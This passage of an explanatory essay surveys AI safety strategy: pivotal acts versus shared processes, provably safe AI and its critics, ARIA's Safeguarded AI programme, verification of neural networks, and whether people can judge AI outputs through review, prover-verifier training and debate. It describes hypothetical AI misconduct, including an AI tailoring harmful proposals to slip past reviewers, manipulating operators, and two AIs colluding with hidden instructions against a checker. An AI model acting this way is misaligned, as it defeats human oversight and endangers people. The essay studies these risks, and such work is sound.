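All these uses seem weak compared with an act that ends the danger at once, but some researchers reject that comparison. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that even planning such an act is harmful. If a company intends to destroy everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to get there first. The company also has to hire people willing to violate other people's property and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

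Critch agreed that the world needs to change course, and proposed that many institutions bring about the change together in what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. A company that built all this alone would be carrying out a pivotal act, but several countries and companies could instead each design, build or install a part. He thought dividing the work this way would alarm fewer people and change the world gradually, though he didn't claim it would succeed.

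Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he chose "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

anonymousaisafety asked how the system would recognise a rogue AI. Nobody has a formal definition, so a prover couldn't show that the detector works. If it watched ten million machines and raised one false alarm per million each day, it would wrongly attack ten machines daily. If it were more cautious, a rogue AI might go unnoticed without having to hack anything.

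Bensinger liked the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the world will need one, people who are too ashamed to discuss the possibility will fail to prepare for that case. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did more harm. Involving more institutions could likewise slow a careful AI project enough for a careless one to overtake it.

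Another commenter answered that the idea of a pivotal act by definition excludes many useful changes, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it works, and convinces a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about two thirds will take safety seriously after five years, though no single year would look pivotal.

Ngo had made a similar complaint using examples from history. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he recalled arguing that a political history book in Yudkowsky's style could not include sentences like "and then we survived the cold war". The world got through those decades without anyone ending the danger of nuclear war in one decisive act. People who assume that only such an act can save them are predicting disaster before they have looked at anything else. Matthew Gray, another participant in the discussion,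 guessed that Yudkowsky would still be much more surprised by a good outcome with AI than by the one with nuclear weapons.

Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". In his view, safe AI systems can lower the risk by contributing to alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unsafe AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Verified software would help use up this free energy, since insecure computers are one such opportunity. A theorem prover can therefore be worth having on Christiano's view even if it never makes a pivotal act possible.

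He also thought that a company strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He found ordinary political influence more promising, though he expected a policy against building powerful AI to be difficult and said COVID had lowered his confidence in humanity's response to new dangers.

Whether many small contributions are enough depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Suppose there is one dangerous period with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and ten independent measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. The first measure lowers the risk only to 45%, but all ten lower it to about 17%. If the risk is instead 20% every year, and all the measures together halve it, the chance of surviving for twenty years rises from about 1% to about 12%, so catastrophe is still very likely. Yudkowsky expects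 the second kind of danger, with more and more people able to cause a catastrophe, so he looks for something that would end the danger. Christiano expects safe AI systems to spread and improve too, which would make the risk fall over time.

Something like a shared process began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's September 2026 report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* lists his three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Current and recently departed employees of AI companies also spoke about the risks at a New York City Council hearing, according to KSAT's October 2026 report *AI industry insiders voice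 alarms to NYC council...*.

By early October the process had not gone much further, and none of the steps taken obliged any company to slow down. Six companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was not binding, according to MercoPress's September 2026 report *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, but it acted alone, after problems with its own agents.

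## Proofs about the physical world

A proof in Lean about a power station relies on a formal description of the station, and it holds for any station that fits that description. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed using such proofs to control powerful AI, which could act only when a proof shows that the action is safe. A theorem prover could then help directly against the danger from AI, but the protection would depend on how well the description matches the world.

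### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most developed version. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. It supplies a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

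A verifier has to approve the AI's outputs before they can affect the world, so people don't need to understand the AI or know how its developers trained it. Each part can be more or less rigorous, as these examples show.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
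| Specification | people judge outcomes by intuition | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | improvised tests | an automatic search for inputs that cause failures | a proof short enough for people to read and understand |

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss problems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders achieved this with calculations and safety margins, mostly without formal proofs, so the comparison also supports a more modest approach.

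They expect AI to do much of the proving. One candidate is a narrow prover that reads only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a proof checker. It would learn little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power.

### A proof about a cold store

Suppose a machine cools a store of vaccines, and let *x* be the number of degrees by which the store is too warm or too cold. Every minute the machine halves the error. Meanwhile the weather, open doors and so on change the temperature by some amount *w*, which is never more than 1 degree in either direction. The new error is

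0.5*x* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ 1.

This is the world model. The vaccines are safe as long as |*x*| ≤ 2, which is the specification. The theorem is that a store that is safe now will still be safe in a minute:

```
theorem stays_safe (x w : ℝ) (hx : |x| ≤ 2) (hw : |w| ≤ 1) :
  |0.5 * x + w| ≤ 2
```

The proof is short:

1. |0.5*x* + *w*| ≤ |0.5*x*| + |*w*| (the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes)
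2. |0.5*x*| ≤ 1 (because |*x*| ≤ 2)
3. |*w*| ≤ 1 (from the world model)
4. |0.5*x* + *w*| ≤ 2 (from lines 1 to 3)

If the store starts safe, the theorem applies to each minute in turn, so the store stays safe forever. A property that every step preserves, like |*x*| ≤ 2 here, is called an invariant.

Suppose *w* is 1.5 every minute during a heatwave. A store that starts at exactly the right temperature is 1.5 degrees too warm after one minute, 2.25 after two and 2.625 after three, and the error keeps rising towards 3. The vaccines spoil. The theorem is still true and Lean still accepts its proof, because the theorem only covers minutes in which |*w*| ≤ 1.

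A more cautious model would have allowed for the heatwave. In general, if the machine leaves a fraction *a* of the error each minute and the disturbance is at most *W*, the invariant is

|*x*| ≤ *W* / (1 − *a*).

With *W* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.5, this guarantees only that the error stays within 3 degrees. To keep it within 2 degrees, the machine has to remove three quarters of the error each minute, so *a* = 0.25. The proof is no harder, but the machine has to be stronger.

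### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Where no proof of safety exists, they expect hostile AGIs to find and exploit a weakness.

Their plan has three steps. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. Next, AI turns these into ordinary programs that come with proofs of their safety, since neural networks are probably too messy inside to verify. Finally, a global standard requires powerful hardware to run only programs that have a suitable proof. In their example, terrorists want to use AGI to design and release a deadly virus. The design program would reject the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not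 spread it.

The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that nothing else can work. If a guarantee has to be a proof, it is almost true by definition that only proofs can guarantee safety. A system without a proof may still be safe, as most bridges are. Tegmark and Omohundro also signed the more cautious 2024 paper, which recommends combining proofs with other methods and mentions another possible route to guarantees through interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside.

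The third step also requires a worldwide agreement. A prover could help produce the proofs, but governments would have to make every supplier of powerful chips demand them.

Some of the proposed specifications are much easier to write than others. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list. The proof would cover only the machine's software and hardware, so it would require no biology. But a terrorist could order a new virus that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious screening system that would reject any sequence usable for making a pathogen or toxin. That system's world model would have to relate the structure of molecules to disease.

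Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said this amounts to asking for something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He said that about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the model would also need quantum chemistry. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Dickson's objections

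In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both papers. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the symbols will only roughly approximate the world for anything as complicated as the threats people worry about most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes his example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had verified that the onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof that it would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

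Another objection is that a perfect model of how things change is no use without data about how they are now. Predicting what a new virus will do to someone would require knowing a great deal about that person's cells. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells.

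Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. The cold-store theorem describes a machine that removes half of the error each minute. If a worn compressor removes only 40%, then *a* = 0.6, and the error can approach 2.5 degrees even in mild weather. A buyer can quickly recheck the theorem on a laptop, but somebody has to inspect the compressor to find the worn part. Customers of an AI service that runs in a distant data centre can't even look at the machine.

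An older, less important objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

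### Conservative models, probabilities and monitors

The defenders mainly reply that a model can leave details unspecified without being wrong. The cold-store model allows any disturbance up to 1 degree, and the proof covers them all, so the model doesn't have to predict the weather. Nobody needs to know the exact starting temperature either, as long as it is within 2 degrees of the target. *In response to critiques* calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps much that can't.

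Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This requirement can easily be too strict. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, with a pedestrian a few metres ahead and five metres to the side. If pedestrians in the model can run at 10 metres per second in any direction, this one can be in front of the car in half a second. The car needs about a second to stop, so no controller can guarantee that the car won't hit the pedestrian. A guarantee would require either slowing the car to a crawl or adding an assumption to the model that pedestrians don't sprint into traffic.

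Physics limits running speed, but human reactions are harder to bound. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers everything people might do. If the model allows every possible reaction to an AI's answer, the verifier has to reject every answer. Accepting an answer requires ruling out some reactions, and no known law of psychology is reliable enough for that.

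Another reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to promise zero failures. Dickson had written that most supporters of the approach hoped for proofs of exactly that. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe called this inaccurate, because the specification can itself allow a certain probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

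(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose the cold-store model fails in at most one minute in a million. The formula then guarantees a 99.8% chance that the store stays safe for a day, but only about a 59% chance that it stays safe for a year (525,600 minutes). This is one reason defenders suggest approving systems for short periods and then verifying them again.

However, the value of ε has to be estimated, and for the cold store the estimate would come from weather records. The rest is a valid calculation from that estimate. This is often the best anyone can do, but it is less helpful against a hostile AI or a saboteur, who could deliberately cause the one-in-a-million minute.

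The third reply is to check the model while the system runs. A monitor can work out *w* from two temperature readings. If a store starts with no error and is 1.5 degrees too warm after a minute, *w* was 1.5, so the model is wrong. The monitor can then switch to a more powerful backup machine that leaves a quarter of the error. In the next minute the error is at most 0.25 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 1.875 degrees, so the vaccines survive.

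But if the store was already 2 degrees too warm, the first such minute takes it to 2.5, and the alarm comes too late. To prevent this, designers can keep the system where the backup can always rescue it. In the cold store, the ordinary machine would run only while |*x*| ≤ 1, and the backup would take over beyond that. For disturbances up to 1.5 degrees, the error then stays within 2:

- If |*x*| ≤ 1, the ordinary machine leaves at most 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 = 2.
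- If |*x*| is between 1 and 2, the backup leaves at most 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.

A proof guarantees safety only within a model, so it makes sense to keep checking whether the model still holds. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of monitoring but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is right if the guarantee is about the world itself.

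These replies work well for a cold store, because its owners control most of what happens there and can measure the rest. They are much weaker for a virus or a persuasive chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it as it unfolds, while a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might try. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form nobody can audit.

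### ARIA's programme

ARIA, a British public research agency, has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. It aimed to show that AI could manage things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

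In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase, on physical applications, and turned to cybersecurity.

Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, she also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA put the £18 million into software tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs together. Ammann lists Dickson's question about the device among the open problems: people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

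The published results on physical systems are preliminary. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and picked out promising uses. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet test whether a guarantee holds in practice.

Cybersecurity offers better precedents. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week stages, while a separate team attacks the results. It has not yet announced the winners of its first call for these projects, and its programme is due to end in late 2027.

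ARIA said it turned to software mainly because of urgency, and didn't claim that physical guarantees were impossible. Still, the programme has moved to the area where the world model is easiest to write. A firewall's designers, for example, have to describe what an attacker can send but not the attacker's body.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it without a model of the physical world. The property people usually prove is local robustness. For example, a verifier might prove that changing every pixel in a particular photograph of a stop sign by up to 1% never changes the network's answer. Another is a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

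According to *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, verifiers can establish such properties for networks of up to about a million neurons in specialised cases. This figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude, because the size of network a verifier can handle depends heavily on the type of network and the property being verified.

One difficulty is that verifiers have to approximate. Suppose two parts of a network each pass on the same input, a number between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the difference between them, which is always 0. A simple verifier that tracks each part's range separately can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. That range may be too wide to prove anything useful, and in a large network the excess width builds up from layer to layer. Cutting the input range into ten equal pieces and checking each one separately narrows the result to between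 −0.1 and 0.1. But an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and even cutting each range in half gives 2<sup>784</sup> cases, about 10<sup>236</sup>.

Even a perfect robustness proof covers only inputs close to the ones people chose. It doesn't establish whether the original answer was right or whether a chatbot's advice will hurt somebody.

It can be easier to prove something about the system that a network controls. Ammann hopes to use neural certificates, mathematical functions that a network learns and a small program can check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be and gets smaller at every step. For the cold store without disturbances, *x*² works, because halving *x* divides *x*² by four. Finding such a function for an electricity grid may be very hard, but people don't need to trust the AI that finds it.

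Another approach is interpretability, since researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove how well it performs without trying every input. In 2024, Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof has to check 64<sup>4</sup>, or nearly 17 million, inputs. The researchers found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave a better bound on its performance. But small errors that their explanations didn't account for accumulated and weakened the bounds, which is a serious obstacle for much larger networks. The result is also limited to a task that people can specify perfectly.

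### Molecular machines from a specification

Fischer's *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests a far more ambitious use of proofs about the physical world. Mathematical laws describe physics and chemistry, so people might be able to write a formal specification for molecular machines and the process of making them. They could then use interactive proofs to extract a design from an AI they don't trust. Fischer thought this would clearly be pivotal if it worked, because people could use such machines to destroy the world's GPUs. He said he wasn't qualified to judge how hard the specification would be to write, or how much of the design work it would leave to the AI.

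The specification would need several parts, and the physics is the part people are closest to being able to write today. Physicists know the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei, but solving them exactly is infeasible for anything large. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates. Storing its full quantum state on a grid with only ten points per coordinate would take 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they usually check against experiments rather than by proving limits on the error. If a proof relies on such an approximation, people could approve a machine that falls apart even though the proof contains no mistakes.

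Dalrymple and colleagues discuss simplified models, each with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. These could be built in layers, from particles to atoms to molecules to fluids, but this would take an immense amount of computing.

Next, people would have to define what the machine should do. "Move a carbon atom from this site to that one" is fairly easy to state. The permitted error rate matters a great deal, because a billionth of a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> atoms. A machine that misplaced one atom in a trillion would still make about 50 mistakes in that speck.

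The surroundings are harder to describe. A stray water molecule may jam a machine that works in a perfect vacuum, so the specification would have to list the temperatures, impurities and radiation that the machine must tolerate. The manufacturing process would have to start from chemicals and instruments that exist today. Chemists know much of this from practice, but they would have to measure the rest. As with the cold store, they could ask for a design that works across a wide range of conditions, although such a design may not exist.

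The safety part of the specification may be impossible to write at present. The machines must not poison people or copy themselves out of control, and defining "poison" requires the missing model of the human body. As with the cancer cures that Christiano imagined, the first design that meets an incomplete specification may be deadly. For the act Fischer had in mind, people would also have to specify how the machines find GPUs all over the world and leave everything else alone.

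Physicists and chemists could probably write a formal specification for one simple molecular part, with help from experts in formal proof and a lot of laboratory work. Somebody would still have to build and test the part, because the proof can't show that the approximations were good enough. Nobody could yet write a specification for a complete system that destroys GPUs and harms no one.

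## Designs, plans and research that people must judge

No program can check whether a new molecular machine is harmless or whether a research plan is wise. People have to read such outputs, test them where they can, and decide whether to act on them. Most proposed pivotal acts depend on these outputs, so it matters how well people can judge work they could not have done themselves.

### From theorems to science

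Ngo and Yudkowsky gave three reasons why an AI scientist is harder to make safe than a theorem prover: people have to judge its results, it has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. Planning an experiment, like planning an attack, means searching for actions with particular effects.

Ngo thought that systems could model the world and act on it to different degrees. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, seemed to him very different from what someone sees and hears while controlling a body. An AI might learn a lot of physics from such files while knowing very little about itself or its training.

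Yudkowsky agreed that a system limited to analysing data it had no part in collecting would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". But he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis. He also cared less about the amount of science than about the kind of thinking it takes. For people in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been hardly easier than making a million, because they would have had to invent the technology either way.

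Ngo also suggested training an AI on experiments that last only hours or days. It might become very good at interpreting data but still lose track of what it was doing after a month, because its training never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky thought a short memory was a sensible precaution but not a dependable one. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could then handle about 4,000.

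### A planner that only writes plans

Three days later, Ngo described a system that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. The situation may be imaginary, and the system never carries out the plan. Ngo distinguished this from an agent that pursues goals in its actual surroundings.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, but he still expected trouble. Rewarding a system for solving imaginary problems doesn't guarantee that its goals will concern only those problems, just as natural selection favored humans who left descendants without making this their only aim. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. Anyone can also use the planner for the real world, without changing its design, by describing the real world to it and following its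 answer.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI who was moderating, pointed out that describing a plan still differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky replied that a single line of code could connect the planner to the world. He also didn't think it would make much difference if people carried out the plan instead. If a superintelligence designs molecular machines, a laboratory makes the same molecules whether the system sends the DNA sequences directly or people read them and retype them into an email.

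Having a person read a sequence before it is used might protect people if the reader can recognise a harmful one, but having someone merely retype it does not. Ngo suggested making the reader's job easier by having the planner give only a broad outline. He also asked whether training could make the planner spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

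Yudkowsky's example of a short outline was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is perfectly safe, but Richard Ngo wouldn't know what to do after reading its output. A useful plan has to contain something that people couldn't work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thought that any search powerful enough to find it would be dangerous.

### AlphaFold and answers that experiments can test

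AlphaFold 2, developed by Google DeepMind, is a narrow system that has been valuable to science without raising most of these problems. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the chain of amino acids that makes up the protein. In 2020 its median score was 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest in which the organisers compare predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. A biologist who doubts a prediction can measure the protein's shape without knowing anything about the neural network.

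AlphaFold doesn't have to persuade anyone, plan experiments or know that people exist. Ngo therefore asked what separates protein folding from designing molecular machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a lot, because if the design work posed no new kind of problem, a successor to AlphaFold 2 might do it just as safely.

He doubted this, but his own record gave him some reason for caution. In 2008 he had argued that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but he hadn't foreseen that a system with so little general intelligence would do it by 2021. He considered a similar surprise in molecular engineering one of the more plausible "miracles" that might save the world.

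A machine design would also be much harder to test than a predicted protein shape. A protein's real shape exists before anyone predicts it, so people can compare the prediction with it. People testing a new machine would have to find out everything it does, including in places where they haven't tried it. A wrong prediction about a protein does little damage in a laboratory, but a machine that copies itself might escape during its first test.

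### Can people check an output that would save the world?

In the 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky made a much more general claim: "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He meant an output that people could safely use to save the world, but only after checking it. As in his argument against weak pivotal acts, people need the AI because it knows something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Those actions take effect in the real world, much of which people don't understand, so people can't work out all the consequences themselves.

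Yudkowsky added that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. Nobody could foresee every effect of even a human opponent's actions if that opponent were equally intelligent and trying to fool them.

He compared a superhuman design to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People could study accurate drawings of it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

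However, if somebody gave them a working air conditioner, they could feel the cold air. The argument is strong against checking a design by thought alone, but weaker against testing it. Testing also has limits. Chlorofluorocarbons, which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners for decades, passed the tests that mattered to their makers. Chemists realised only in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

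The argument also leaves out acts that people understand but can't complete in time. An AI might do years of ordinary work in a week, in pieces that people could check one by one. Ngo had suggested two acts that might not require superhuman invention. One was to monitor AI projects so well that the United States and China could work together without fearing a secret race. The other was to give world leaders proofs or demonstrations of the danger convincing enough to make them slow down. People can check a demonstration by repeating it. But Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that neither act was strong enough, since monitoring and warnings work only if governments respond.

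### Is judging easier than producing?

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano called the claim about checkable outputs probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, judging a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. In arithmetic, for example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, in a minute.

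In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He thought people got this intuition from NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints a word and finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

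That doesn't refute Christiano, because people can choose which programs to accept. If they need one that stops, they can accept only programs simple enough to check. They could likewise demand that an AI's design come with experiments they can repeat. The remaining dispute is whether any design they can check this way would be powerful enough for a pivotal act.

Wentworth also gave a more practical example, a portable air conditioner with one hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks into the building to replace it. The owner feels cold air from the machine and gives it a good review, without noticing how much warm air is coming in elsewhere. A second hose would prevent most of this leakage. Buyers can easily judge whether the air feels cold, but not whether another design would have cooled the building better.

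Experts often disagree about research too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Reviewers have no test of a paper's importance that compares to seeing whether a bridge stands.

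### One harmful proposal in a thousand

Even imperfect reviewers can make people much safer. Suppose 1% of an AI's proposals are harmful, and reviewers reject 90% of the harmful ones and accept 95% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would accept 94,050 sound ones and 100 harmful ones, so about 0.1% of the accepted proposals would be harmful.

| Proposals | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
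| Harmful | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sound | 99,000 | 94,050 |

About 1 in 940 accepted proposals is harmful, so the review has made accepted proposals roughly ten times safer. In general, if a share *h* of the proposals is harmful, and reviewers accept a share *m* of the harmful ones and *a* of the sound ones, the harmful share of accepted proposals is

*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)*a*).

With a second group of reviewers who make unrelated mistakes, about 1 in 9,000 approved proposals would be harmful. That may be good enough if each proposal can do only limited damage. But if a single harmful proposal could cause a catastrophe, people who use a thousand proposals after only one review have about a 65% chance of using at least one that is harmful.

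The calculation also assumes that reviewers always catch 90% of harmful proposals, but they will catch fewer if the AI selects proposals for their ability to pass. Suppose the AI writes 20 versions of each harmful proposal, each version has an independent 10% chance of fooling the reviewers, and the AI can predict which versions will. The chance that at least one version would fool them is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If the AI submits one such version of each harmful proposal that has one, about 0.9% of accepted proposals are harmful, almost the same share as without any review.

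This can happen without any intention to deceive. Developers who train an AI on human ratings reward whatever people rate highly, including mistakes the raters fail to notice. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky stressed that people make regular, predictable errors when they rate things, so a system that learns to predict their ratings will learn those errors too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, similarly expect that the mistakes in research done by AI will increasingly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If the AI is hostile, even the 1% figure means little, because the AI can decide how many harmful proposals to write.

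### Helping people judge

One remedy is to train an AI to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier had to learn to recognise increasingly clever mistakes.

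The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions. But training the helpful prover raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone. The method also required known answers to train the verifier, and nobody has these for a new design.

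In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge has to settle only the points on which they disagree. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

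In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two AI advisers who took opposite sides or to a single adviser. Those who heard both sides were 4% to 10% more accurate. The debates helped both people who began with mainstream views and those who began with sceptical ones, but helped the sceptical group less.

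These studies show that debate can help people who have less information than the debaters. However, the researchers already knew the right answers, and in the story experiment a debater could quote a passage that settled the question. A debater arguing about a design that relies on unknown facts about the world may have nothing comparable to quote.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, also question whether such methods work for research. A debate can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of these may still be hard. For example, researchers often study deception in a model they have trained to deceive. A judge would have to decide how much such an experiment reveals about a model that may have learned to deceive in another way. Experts might disagree about this even after hearing both sides.

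Two AIs might also cooperate against the judge, as Yudkowsky had warned when Christiano proposed questioning separate AIs. In the 2022 essay he imagined one AI designing molecular machines and another checking the design. The designer includes hidden instructions for building a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker understands the offer and approves the design. No experiment on debate has tested systems with anything like these abilities.

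### Alignment research by AI

By 2026, researchers had begun testing AI systems on parts of alignment research, the pivotal act that Ngo had suggested first. The results depended heavily on how people could judge them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they ask whether experiments support a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mainly have to think about the arguments. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. He would then use that automated research to find better ways of judging the rest.

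Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied number-go-up work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that people had already built tests for, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each fault, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each proposal received about half an hour of training on one chip. The AI researchers shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

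A separate program scored every retrained model by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it had closed:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model's score on an honesty test rises from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The program took the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five such tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

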